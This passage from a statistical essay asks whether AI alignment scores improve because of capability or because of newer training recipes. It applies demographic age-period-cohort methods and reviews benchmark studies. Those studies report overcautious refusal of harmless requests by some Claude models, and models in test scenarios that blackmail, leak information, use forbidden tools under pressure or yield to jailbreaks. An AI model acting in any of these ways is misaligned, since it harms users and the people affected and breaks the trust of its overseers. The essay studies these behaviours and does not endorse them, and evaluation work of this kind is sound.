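If a model has ten times the physical compute of its predecessor and a recipe one year newer, its E is higher by 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The predicted rise is 1.2 in all three rows: 0.2 + 1.0 in the top row, 0.3 + 0.9 in the middle row and 3 − 1.8 in the bottom row.

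The −1.8 looks strange because it would mean that larger training runs damage behaviour almost as much as the resulting capability improves it. But nobody can test that coefficient directly, because nobody can change C while E and V stay fixed. Rejecting the bottom row is probably sensible, but that judgement rests on plausibility rather than on the data.

Suppose a rival developer finds a way to train ten times more efficiently but copies none of the behavioural work in other companies' recipes. Its E rises by 1 and its C stays the same. If the top row is true, its new model behaves no better than its last one. If the bottom row is true, the score rises by 2, as much as two years of new recipes would add at fixed compute. Past releases in which efficiency and behavioural training always advanced together fit both rows equally well.

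### How fast recipes improve

The value of g matters to the example, and estimates of it differ by a factor of nine. The low estimate comes from an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, where Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025 and found a gain of 1.57 times a year. The high estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, where MIRI, a nonprofit research institute, tracked the least compute any model had used to reach a given level of capability.

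Most of the others lie in between. *The Price of Progress* (2025) takes the fall in the price of running open models, divides out the effect of cheaper hardware, and gets a factor of about 3 a year. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) regressed the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, on compute, release period and developer. They found that progress shared across the field amounted to a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024.

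In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch's index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) dealt more carefully with the correlation between compute and date. They looked for families of models that differed in size but shared a recipe, and found three with enough data, all Llama models from Meta. Within a family, a larger model can't owe its advantage to a newer recipe, so the comparison isolates the effect of compute. Removing that effect from the overall trend left a gain of about 6 times a year from better recipes, whereas an ordinary regression on compute and date gave 20 times.

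The last column of the table shows how strong the effect of capability would have to be in the running example if recipes had no effect of their own.

| Estimate | Gain per year | g | βE if βV = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7× | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5× | 0.54 | 1.9 |
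| Ho and colleagues, 2025, shared recipes | 6× | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | 10× | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, regression | 20× | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| MIRI | 60× | 1.8 | 0.6 |

These studies measure different things. Patel and Han left out reinforcement learning and synthetic data, while MIRI's figure describes models catching up with a level that others had already reached. But the two rows from the 2025 paper concern the same index and differ by a factor of three solely because of the method. Epoch's best guess has an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50 times a year. A value of 0.5 is therefore reasonable only as a round number for an example. Even an exact value would only change the slope of the solution line and wouldn't identify a point on it.

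Most of these estimates are somewhat circular. An analyst needs g to describe how capability depends on compute and vintage, but usually estimates it by regressing capability on compute and date, which have risen together. The 2024 paper lists this among its limitations.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, adds that developers choose their compute after seeing how good their algorithms are. A company with excellent algorithms may also be rich enough to train on more data. Or it may already be winning and see no need to. Either way, some of the hidden quality of the algorithms gets mixed up with the effect of scale. In Whitfill's simplified model, which deals with the amount of training data D, the estimated effect of data is the true effect multiplied by

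1 + (covariance of log D with hidden quality) / (variation in log D left after removing its time trend)

The more closely the amount of data follows the calendar, the smaller the denominator and the larger the error. In simulations where true progress was 45 per cent a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and hidden quality lowered the estimate to 16.5 per cent, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93 per cent.

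The effect of data is about 0.37 in experiments that hold algorithms fixed, but about 0.04 in the 2024 paper. Whitfill's first guess is therefore that the paper's estimate of progress is nine times too high, which would reduce g from 0.43 to about 0.05. He warns that the two figures could differ for many other reasons. In the paper, Anson Ho and his coauthors attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Ho, the first author, nonetheless called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in the Epoch newsletter.

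A single g for everyone is also too simple. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which the gain from a better algorithm grows with compute. Developers also do not all have the same recipe at the same time. After allowing for compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues still found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. At g = 0.5, that gap equals more than three years of progress between models from the same company and period.

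Replacing gV with each model's actual efficiency would not remove the dependence, because effective compute would still be the product of compute and efficiency. But two models of the same date and compute could then differ in capability. To use that variation, the analyst has to assume that whatever made one recipe more efficient had no other effect on the model's behaviour.

### When compute also follows the calendar

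Even the two identified sums are hard to estimate in practice. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) notes that training compute and the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete each grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. If compute doubles every six months, the rate used by Ho and colleagues (2024), C rises by 0.6 a year. In the running example, the score of a typical new model then rises by 0.6 × 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.12 a year. Sums of 0.7 and 0.7 would also give 1.12, so with only a record of typical models, we could not tell which pair is correct.

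This obstacle is practical, not algebraic, because a developer can always train a small model with a new recipe. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.5. A few more such exceptions would make the two sums much easier to estimate.

### Benchmark capability against release date

Analysts who measure capability with benchmarks do not need g or the identity, because they test the models directly. Epoch's index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. This puts models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The scale has its own identification problem, because adding the same constant to every capability and every difficulty does not change any predicted score. Epoch settles this by convention,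 setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The convention loses no information, because only differences between models matter.

On this index, the best models gained about 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have gained about 14 points a year since the first appeared in September 2024. The second trend is very straight. The line Epoch AI fitted to models up to June 2026 reaches 165.8 in mid-September, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the leading model that month, scored 166.

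A trend this regular makes it hard to separate capability from date. Statisticians measure the problem with R², here the share of the variation in capability that a straight line in release date accounts for. An R² of 0 means that the two are unrelated, and an R² of 1 means an exact dependence. In a regression that includes both, the correlation multiplies the variance of the estimated capability effect by

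1 / (1 − R²)

which is called the variance inflation factor. The comparison is with an equally large set of models that has the same spread of capability but no relation to date. If R² is 0.95, the factor is 1/0.05 = 20. Standard errors are square roots of variances, so they grow by a factor of about 4.5. An estimate of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.10 would be fairly convincing. With a standard error of 0.45, it would be compatible with a strong effect, no effect or harm.

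Epoch's published scores and dates give these values:

| Models | R² of capability on date | Standard errors grow by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 record-setting models before reasoning, 2023 to early 2025 | 0.79 | 2.2 |
| 13 Claude models, Opus 4 to Opus 5 | 0.90 | 3.1 |
| The 8 largest of those, without Sonnet and Haiku | 0.96 | 5.0 |
| 13 record-setting reasoning models, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 0.98 | 6.9 |

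More data helps here, which it never does when the dependence is exact. But offsetting twenty times the variance takes twenty times as many models. Anthropic released those 13 Claude models in fourteen months, and at that pace, releasing twenty times as many would take more than twenty years.

The figure for record-setters is partly an artefact of selection. Epoch includes a model in that series only if it beats every earlier model, so the scores have to rise with the date. But people who track the frontier by following the best model at each moment make the same selection.

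### Which models break the pattern

The estimate depends on the variation in capability that remains after removing the trend. In the Claude series, much of this variation comes from the cheaper Sonnet and Haiku models, and dropping them raises R² from 0.90 to 0.96. OpenAI released GPT-5 nano on the same day as GPT-5, but nano scores 141 and GPT-5 scores 150. Developers who trail the leaders also add variation. Mistral Medium 3.5 appeared five days after GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and scored 16 points lower. According to Epoch AI, the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points in 2026.

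These small models may be poor guides to how capability affects alignment scores at the frontier. Developers often make a small model by distillation, training it on the outputs of a larger one. The small model may learn the larger model's way of responding without its ability, and the two would then get similar alignment scores even if capability mattered a lot among models trained independently. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate for a related reason, since the small model's compute total doesn't include the compute used to train the larger one. A small model may also score well because it can't carry out an elaborate deception, or badly because it loses track of its instructions.

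Models from trailing developers also differ in recipe. Comparing Mistral Medium 3.5 with GPT-5.5 holds the date nearly fixed, but the two companies have their own data, training methods and attitudes to safety. The analyst can give each developer its own baseline, as Mertens and colleagues do for capability. The remaining variation then comes mostly from differences in size within each company, so the analysis again relies on the distilled models.

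The variation among the largest models is so small that some of it is probably noise. The eight large Claude models typically lie about 1.4 points from their own trend line, while Epoch's 90 per cent intervals extend about 2 points either side of the score for Opus 4.8 and about 3 for Fable 5. Opus 5, which Anthropic found better aligned than Mythos 5, came out six weeks after Fable 5 and scores 0.9 points lower. This is a useful exception if the difference is real. Some of the uncertainty is common to neighbouring models and would cancel in a comparison. The rest biases the estimated effect of capability towards zero, so a regression would tend to attribute some of that effect to the date.

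### Whether the speed-up of 2024 separates them

Capability growth sped up in 2024. If capability had instead risen linearly with release date, an alignment trend could have followed either one. Since changes in slope are easier to identify than slopes themselves, one might look for a matching change in the alignment trend.

Suppose an alignment score rose by 1.2 points a year while capability rose by 6, and then by 2.8 points a year while capability rose by 14. If everything else associated with the date had the same effect every year, the extra 8 points of capability must account for the extra 1.6 points of alignment, or 0.2 per point. Capability would then account for both trends in full, since 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 and 14 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the date would have no remaining effect.

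The weak premise is that everything else was steady. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that developers began using more reinforcement learning, having models write out their reasoning, and spending more computation on each answer, all within the same few months. So the recipe changed just when the capability trend did. Once the analyst allows the recipe's own effect to change too, many answers fit the same alignment trend:

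| Effect per point of capability | Recipe's effect per year, before | Recipe's effect per year, after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

There is reason to think the recipe's effect changed and, for a time, worsened. The misbehaviour that worried Leike in early 2025 may have come from heavy reinforcement learning, the models' added capability, or both.

Comparing old and new kinds of model released in the same months does not solve the problem either. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which it made by training V3 further to reason, in January 2025. They score 133 and 140 on the index. Release date can hardly explain a difference in their behaviour, because they came out less than four weeks apart, but the extra training changed both capability and recipe, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of those two.

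The shape of the bend is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places a 90 per cent acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Epoch's later report found that separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted new results best, with a jump between the lines as well as a change of slope. On simulated data with no acceleration, the method that Ho and colleagues used in 2025 to detect acceleration still reported it 38 per cent of the time on average. Three of the four measures in Epoch's later report sped up, mainly in mathematics and programming. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with five attempts and no outside tools, did not, so an analyst who used it to measure capability would find no bend.

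If the trend in alignment really changed at the same time as the speed-up, that counts against explanations that involve only steady change. To separate the effect of capability from that of the training recipe, we would want capability growth to speed up or slow down for a reason that didn't change the recipe, such as a sudden chip shortage. Whitfill suggests looking for such events to measure g, and they would also help with alignment, as long as developers didn't respond by changing how they trained their models.

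## What comparisons across released models have found

In 2025 and 2026, several groups each gave many released models the same behavioural test and checked whether the results were related to release date, size or capability. None included both benchmark capability and release date in the same regression, so each result combines several effects. The combination differs between studies, which explains some of their disagreement.

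### Release date, with size held fixed

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested the most models, 72 released between January 2024 and April 2026. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot. Each prompt contained a description of a patient room, a list of 11 actions the robot could take, and one of 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medication. GPT-5.4 judged the responses against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. A model's violation rate, the share of its responses that broke at least one principle, ranged from 6 to 98 per cent, with a mean of 54 per cent.

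Newer models broke the principles less often. The rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61, where −1 would mean that every model did better than every older one. The correlation was weaker among proprietary models alone (−0.40) and among open-weight models, which anyone can download (−0.46). So part of the overall correlation probably arises because proprietary models had a lower median violation rate (24 per cent, against 73 per cent for open-weight models) and seem to have been newer on average.

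All the models had the same instructions and the same judge, so a change in the test can't have produced this trend. The older models had been available for longer, but that probably matters little because the instructions were plain requests, without any tricks that attackers had discovered since release.

For open-weight models the number of parameters is public, so Nakao and Takemoto could separate date from size. They fitted

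violation rate = 0.692 − 0.105 × size − 0.130 × date + family baseline

to 45 models, with size on a log scale and both variables in standard deviations from their means. At a given date, a model one standard deviation larger had a violation rate 10.5 percentage points lower (95 per cent interval 5.5 to 15.4). At a given size, a model one standard deviation newer had a rate 13 points lower (8.5 to 17.6). A second regression, on the 12,150 individual responses, agreed: either step roughly halved the odds of a violation.

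The paper does not report the correlation between model size and release date, but its standard errors and simple correlations imply a value of about −0.25. The newer open-weight models were, if anything, slightly smaller. Because the correlation is weak, the variance inflation factor is only about 1.07, and the coefficients for size and date are far easier to estimate than in a series of flagship models.

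Nakao and Takemoto never define "family", but they seem to use it for a series with a common name. They count Google's Gemma and Gemini separately, and they appear to count medical models that other groups built from Llama as Llama. Four families had at least two open-weight members, presumably Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Microsoft's Phi. Nakao and Takemoto gave each family a random intercept, a baseline drawn from a common distribution, and estimated the variance of these baselines to be zero. They take this as tentative evidence that size and recency explain the differences between families.

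But a variance of zero also means that the regression makes no adjustment for family, so the date coefficient still includes comparisons between developers. The 17 Llama models, for example, all derive from series that Meta released in 2024, and their violation rates averaged 81 per cent. The Qwen and Gemma models, which include much more recent releases, averaged 63 and 64 per cent. Their rates could be lower because the models are newer, or because Alibaba and Google trained their models differently from Meta.

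Size is also an imperfect measure of capability. If size stands in for training compute, this regression has the same form as the earlier one on compute and vintage, so the size coefficient estimates βE + βC and the date coefficient estimates gβE + βV, with the signs reversed because more violations are worse. Nakao and Takemoto think the date effect points to better alignment methods, but they also cite a "densing law", which says that the capability developers can fit into a model of a given size doubles about every 3.5 months. So at a given size, a newer model is usually more capable too.

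This could account for the whole date effect. The paper does not give the standard deviations, so suppose they are a factor of four in size and eight months in date. By the densing law, eight months of progress is worth a 4.9-fold increase in size. If capability were all that mattered, the date coefficient would be

−0.105 × (log 4.9 / log 4) = −0.12

which is close to the −0.130 that they found. If the doubling took ten months, the same calculation would give −0.04 and leave most of the effect to recipes. The regression fits both accounts equally well.

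A model can also get a low violation rate by refusing everything. To check for this, Nakao and Takemoto wrote a harmless version of each instruction and counted refusals. Across all 72 models, refusals of harmless instructions had almost no relation to violations. Among the seven Claude models, however, those with fewer violations refused more harmless instructions (rank correlation −0.89), and Claude Opus 4.6 refused a third of them. Some of the improvement across Claude releases may therefore come from extra caution.

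### Capability, with the date left out

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, measured capability more directly, by averaging each model's standardised scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They compared this average with behaviour in fictional scenarios that gave each model 100 chances to blackmail someone or leak information. OpenAI's o3-mini did so 1 per cent of the time and Mistral Large 85 per cent. The safety score counts how often a model did neither, so a positive correlation means more capable models behaved better.

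| Models | Number | Rank correlation of capability with safety |
|---|---|---|
| First panel | 21 | −0.45 |
| Added in the first stage | 6 | +0.54 |
| Added in the second stage | 13 | +0.01 |
| All added models | 19 | +0.07 |
| Everything pooled | 40 | −0.16 |

In the first panel, more capable models were more likely to blackmail or leak, but among the added models capability made almost no difference. The correlation is 0.27 higher in the pooled panel than in the first, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.25 to +0.78, so chance could explain the change.

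Wang and colleagues treat a generational change in the link between capability and misbehaviour as possible but unproven. They list no release dates, and they call the additions a 2026 expansion because they ran those tests in July 2026. The first panel covers models from 2024 and 2025, and the added models include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The added models are therefore probably newer on average, but they are not a separate generation. A different mix of developers doesn't explain the change in the correlation by itself either. When Wang and colleagues drew groups of 21 models from the whole pool, with the same mix of developers as the first panel, the median correlation was −0.17.

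The result also depends on the kind of misbehaviour. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, the correlation between capability and safety was +0.08 in the first panel and +0.34 in the expanded one.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) also found little relation, using a test designed so that ability should not matter. Each of 12 models had a task and two tools for completing it, one safe and one that its instructions described as harmful and off limits. The safe tool always returned an error. Messages then increased the pressure on the model in 12 steps, for example by bringing a deadline closer. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model used the forbidden tool. The average was 47 per cent, with o3 lowest at 10.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 79.

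The correlation between this score and the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, was about 0.10. Sehwag and colleagues link the positive correlation to unsafe choices in one place and to safety in another, but it is so small that the direction hardly matters. They conclude that capability is "largely decoupled" from safety, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from 12 models. By the usual approximation, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.50 to +0.64, so capability could still improve or worsen safety considerably.

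Small changes to the test also changed the models' scores by very different amounts. When the researchers gave the forbidden tool an innocent-sounding name but kept the warning about its consequences, o4-mini's score rose from 16 to 59 per cent. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score, already at 78 per cent, rose by less than a point. Renaming the tool could therefore be enough to change a correlation between score and capability.

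Neither study held release date fixed. Their correlations combine the effect of capability with the effects of everything that varied alongside it, including the recipe and the developer.

### Models from the same developer

Comparing models from the same developer controls for whatever stays constant about that company. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) does this with two generations of models from four developers. Professional testers wrote 726 prompts, half of them with images, to draw out harmful answers. Human annotators then gave the responses 82,256 harm ratings.

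| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Attack success | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 19 → 27 | +8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 → 19 | +10 |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B | Pixtral Large | 62 → 55 | −7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus | Qwen Omni | 39 → 34 | −5 |

By this measure, safety got worse at the two developers with the safer models and improved at the other two. Each row combines every change between two releases, including capability, training recipe and release date. Pixtral Large is much larger than Pixtral 12B, so Mistral's improvement may be due more to size than to anything newer about the model.

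The date of the test also changed. Seventeen annotators rated the earlier models and twelve rated the later ones. The standard errors for comparisons between generations are about four times those within the first generation, as one would expect if few people rated both generations. If the second group was stricter, all the later models would look worse than they were. If this added 8 points to every later rate, for example, then OpenAI's models did not change, Anthropic's got worse by only 2 points, and Mistral's improved by 15. The 17-point gap between Anthropic's change and Mistral's would remain, because a shift common to all the models does not affect it.

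The paper's text and table also give different figures for the first generation. For GPT-4o on text-only prompts, for instance, the text gives an attack success rate of 4 per cent and the table gives 30 per cent. With the figures in the text, the rises for OpenAI and Anthropic would be larger and Alibaba's improvement would disappear.

The rises may also partly reflect fewer refusals rather than worse training. The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright much less often than their predecessors, and a model that answers more questions has more chances to say something harmful. This fits the hospital-robot results, where Claude models with fewer violations refused harmless requests more often. A developer that tries to reduce needless refusals in its next model may lower its score on one test while raising it on another.

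Wang and colleagues had enough models from six developers to calculate a separate correlation between capability and safety for each:

| Developer | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.71 | +0.67 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.59 | +0.64 | 8 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Google | −0.60 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Alibaba | −0.90 | +0.80 | 5 |
| Mistral | −1.00 | −0.40 | 4 |
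| Weighted mean | −0.14 | +0.26 | |

The first mean is near zero because large positive and negative values offset each other, which doesn't mean that capability makes no difference within each company. But the individual figures are very uncertain. Four models will fall into exactly reverse order by chance one time in 24, so even Mistral's −1.00 isn't strong evidence.

The positive figures for Anthropic and OpenAI agree with the hospital-robot study, where violations fell steadily across Claude and GPT releases but less consistently for Gemini and Qwen. In PropensityBench, OpenAI's score fell from 46 per cent for GPT-4o to 33 for o3-mini and 10.5 for o3, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored nearly 80. Perhaps capability helps at some companies and not at others. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic and OpenAI put more work into the behaviour of each new model, which was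 also more capable. The correlations can't separate these two explanations, because comparing models from the same company controls for practices that stay the same but not for changes in how it trains them.

Models of different sizes from one generation give a cleaner comparison, because their dates are close and their recipes are probably similar. In PropensityBench, Llama 3.1 70B used the forbidden tool less often than Llama 3.1 8B (55.4 against 66.5 per cent), and o3 used it less often than the smaller o4-mini (10.5 against 15.8). But Gemini 2.5 Pro used it more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash (79 against 68). The first two pairs agree with the size effect Nakao and Takemoto found, and the third shows the opposite.

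Differences in release date usually stand for general changes in the field, but they can't when two models come out almost together. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 on 15 October 2025, 16 days after the larger Sonnet 4.5. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice that someone has inserted words into their earlier replies, as some safety tests do. Haiku 4.5 was one of four models, out of eight, that noticed more often than chance would predict. If Haiku 4.5 beat Sonnet 4.5 at such a task, an effect attributed to release date would reflect whatever Anthropic did differently when it trained the smaller model, because little in the field changes in 16 days.

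### How the choice of models changes the sign

The correlation between capability and alignment can be positive or negative depending on which releases are in the sample. This can happen even if capability has exactly the same effect on every model. Suppose that

S = μ + βE·E + βV·V + error

where S is the alignment score, E is capability in index points and V is recipe vintage in years. A study that regresses S on E and leaves out V estimates, on average,

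βE + δβV

where δ is how many years newer the recipe tends to be for each extra point of capability in the sample. The researchers' choice of models determines δ.

Let βE be −0.1 and βV be 2, so that each point of capability lowers the score slightly and each year of better recipes raises it by 2. Three samples would give these results:

| Sample | δ | Apparent effect of a point of capability |
|---|---|---|
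| Models with recipes of the same date | 0 | −0.10 |
| Record-setting models, gaining 14 points a year | 0.071 | +0.04 |
| Old flagship models and newer small ones | −0.02 | −0.14 |

In this example, capability worsens alignment, but someone who looked only at the record-setting models would conclude that it improves alignment. This happens because newer recipes improve alignment, and the most capable models also have the newest recipes. If capability and newer recipes both improved alignment, capability could appear to worsen it only in a sample where newer models tended to be less capable.

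The mix of developers can have the same kind of influence. In the expanded panel of Wang, Han and colleagues, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks 99 per cent of the time, Grok 4.3 70 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 19 per cent, although the three had similar capability scores. If the most capable models in a sample come from the developers who take the most care over behaviour, the effect of that care will look like an effect of capability.

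Some of the changes in sign are probably noise. Wang, Han and colleagues compared two safety benchmarks that seemed to rank seven models in nearly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

Release dates are public, so anyone could add them to the 40 blackmail-and-leak scores and check whether capability still matters among models released on the same date. The 45 open-weight models in the hospital-robot study may be a better place to start. Size and date are only weakly related there, so capability and date should also vary fairly independently. The analysis would still need a benchmark score for each model.

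## Constraints that give a single answer

Adding one equation picks out a single point on the solution line. Demographers have done this by leaving out a variable, assuming that two groups have equal effects, fixing one slope at a value they could defend, or using an estimator that imposes a constraint automatically. The answer fits the data equally well whether or not the added equation is true, so its credibility depends on the reason for believing that equation.

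### Leaving a variable out

Leaving out a variable is by far the most common choice, according to Fosse and Winship, and researchers often do it without saying so. Leaving out cohort assumes that it has no slope and no bends, and comparing fit can test only the assumption about bends.

In *Moore–Penrose Estimators of Age–Period–Cohort Effects*, Fosse and Winship (2018) simulated data for 25,000 people in five age groups and five periods. The true slopes per group were 0.5 for age, 1.5 for period and 2 for cohort, and the cohort effect was exactly linear. They then compared models by AIC and BIC, two standard scores that combine fit with a penalty for extra coefficients. The model without cohort scored better on both. Its coefficients imply slopes of about −1.5 for age and 3.5 for period, so it omits the largest of the three effects and gives the age effect the wrong sign.

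A plot of alignment against release date correctly describes what happened. In the running example, it would show typical new models improving by 1.12 points a year. But crediting that whole slope to better training assumes that capability and compute have no effect. Similarly, plotting alignment against capability and crediting the whole slope to capability assumes that better training has no effect.

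Curvature offers a partial test here too. Suppose the effect of capability bends, so that it includes a term κE². Since E = C + gV,

κE² = κC² + 2κgCV + κg²V²

Compute and vintage may have curved effects of their own, which would also produce C² and V² terms. But if the three effects add up, only capability can produce a CV term. Four models are enough to look for it: a small and a large one trained with an old recipe, and a small and a large one trained with a new recipe. The analyst subtracts the gain from extra compute under the old recipe from the gain under the new one. With κ = 0.1, g = 0.5, ten times the compute and a recipe one year newer, the difference is 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1.

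A result of zero would show that the effect of capability is linear, but not that it is absent, because slopes of 0, 0.2 and 2 would all give zero. A result of 0.1 would not prove that capability matters either, since a new recipe might work better on large models, or the scores might be flattening as they approach a ceiling.

Analysts who measure capability with benchmarks have less reason to leave it out of the regression. Demographers drop a variable because they can't estimate all three slopes. Benchmark capability and release date are only correlated, so an analyst can include both and test the linear and nonlinear effects of capability. Among flagship models the interval for the linear slope will be very wide, but reporting it is more honest than reporting a precise slope and attributing it to the wrong variable.

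### Setting two groups equal

In 1973 the sociologist Karen Mason and her colleagues proposed a constraint that looks much milder. The analyst assumes that two groups, usually neighbouring ages, periods or cohorts, have the same effect. Only one value of v makes that true, and it determines all three slopes. This was the most common approach in the 1970s and 1980s.

To see how it works, take the vocabulary example, with θ1 = 3 and θ2 = −2, and suppose that the age effects at five successive ages depart from a straight line by 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2. From the first age to the second, the departure falls by 3. If those two ages have the same effect, the straight line must rise by 3 to cancel the fall. Other pairs give other answers:

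| Ages declared equal | Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Second and third | 1 | 2 | −4 |
| Third and fourth | −1 | 4 | −6 |
| Fourth and fifth | −3 | 6 | −8 |

All four rows fit the data identically. An analyst can choose a constraint by accident. In Bell's example, 18- and 19-year-olds are labelled as one group. This seemingly harmless rounding breaks the exact dependence among age, period and cohort, so the software returns a single answer.

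In *Estimable Functions of Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* (1982), Willard Rodgers warned that such a constraint seems trivial but is "exquisitely precise". Suppose a study covers ten periods, and the analyst sets the first two period effects equal when the second is really 0.1 higher. The only way to meet this constraint without worsening the fit is to lower the slope of the period effects by 0.1 per period. Over the nine steps from the first period to the tenth, the error grows to 0.9. The age and cohort slopes rise by 0.1 per step to compensate. With ten age groups, the effect for the oldest is 0.9 too high relative to the youngest, and with nineteen cohorts, the effect for the last is 1.8 too high relative to the first.

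Rodgers added that measurement error can distort the estimates in the same way even when the constraint is exactly right. If the two periods are equal but survey noise makes them appear to differ by 0.1, the analyst tilts the age, period and cohort trends by 0.1 to remove a difference that isn't real.

Advocates of the method, including Fienberg, held that the equality should come from theory. The usual example of good practice again concerns tuberculosis. In 1985, Mason and Smith assumed, for substantive reasons, that the effects of ages 5 to 9 and 10 to 14 were equal. Fosse and Winship treat that study as an exception and call most of the constraints in use arbitrary. They also suggest declaring several groups equal at once, because the data can then contradict the assumptions. In the table above, declaring both the first pair and the last pair equal would require the age slope to be 3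 and −3 at the same time.

The counterpart for AI is a pair of models that differ in efficiency but that a developer documents as sharing the behavioural part of their training. For instance, a developer might apply the same examples of good behaviour and the same reward model to last year's base model and this year's. At equal compute, a difference in their scores would then come from capability. A pair that shares the whole recipe and differs only in training compute doesn't select a point on the line, because comparing the two models gives βE + βC, which is already identified when compute and vintage vary separately.

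Rodgers's warning applies in full. Suppose a developer settles a new recipe every quarter, and the true effects are 0.2 for capability, 0 for compute and 0.9 a year for recipes. The third and fourth recipes are documented as having the same behavioural training, but someone made a small undocumented fix that raised the score by 0.1. If an analyst treats that step as zero, the estimated recipe effect falls by 0.1 a quarter, from 0.9 a year to 0.5. To keep the fit, the estimated capability effect has to rise fivefold, from 0.2 to 1.0, and the compute effect has to fall from 0 to −0.8. Over ten recipes at fixed compute, the analyst attributes to capability 0.9 points that the recipes produced.

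Even so, the constraint is easier to justify here than in demography. A company's records can show whether two models received the same behavioural training, whereas no record could show that two ages have equal effects. A company with several such pairs of models could check them against one another. The method is unsuitable for an outsider who has only one sentence from a system card, because people ordinarily use "the same recipe" to cover far larger differences than the arithmetic allows.

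### Fixing a slope for a stated reason

Bell thinks it is often better to make a strong assumption openly than a mild-looking one whose strength readers can't see. A researcher might set the period slope to zero, or set the age slope to a value that medical knowledge supports. Setting the period slope to zero is less drastic than leaving period out, since single years can still fall above or below the flat trend. Bell cites a study of self-rated health in which Delaruelle and colleagues assumed no period trend and found a strong age effect and no cohort effects. He concedes that such assumptions are controversial. A flat period trend is hard to defend for most outcomes because so much changes over calendar time.

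For AI models, the three variables are test date, release date and time since release, and there is a much better reason to set the effect of time since release to zero. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a saved file of weights doesn't change. This is a physical reason to think that the passage of time has no effect on the model itself.

Suppose an evaluator scored four models when they came out and then retested them all in January 2026:

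| Release date | Score at release | Score in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| January 2024 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| January 2025 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| January 2026 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

The release-day scores rise by 0.8 a year and the retest scores by 0.5. Let α, π and γ be the yearly effects of time since release, test date and release date. On release day the time since release is always zero, so the release-day scores rise by γ + π. In the retest all models have the same test date, but each newer model has been out for a year less, so the retest scores rise by γ − α. Setting α to zero gives γ = 0.5 and π = 0.3.

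The test has therefore become more lenient by 0.3 points a year, perhaps because of a new judge model or easier scenarios. Scores appeared to improve by 2.4 points between 2023 and 2026, of which 1.5 came from better models and 0.9 from the more lenient test. Without the assumption about α, the evaluator would know only that α + π = 0.3.

The assumption can fail when people test models through a developer's online service, as many do, because the same name can refer to different weights in different months. Even if the weights stay the same, the developer may change the instructions or filters around them. If such silent updates raise the scores of old models by 0.1 a year, then α is 0.1, the true improvement between models is 0.6 a year, and the drift is only 0.2 a year. Evaluators can avoid this problem by keeping their own copy of a model with downloadable weights. For closed models, they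 have to trust the developer to leave a dated version unchanged.

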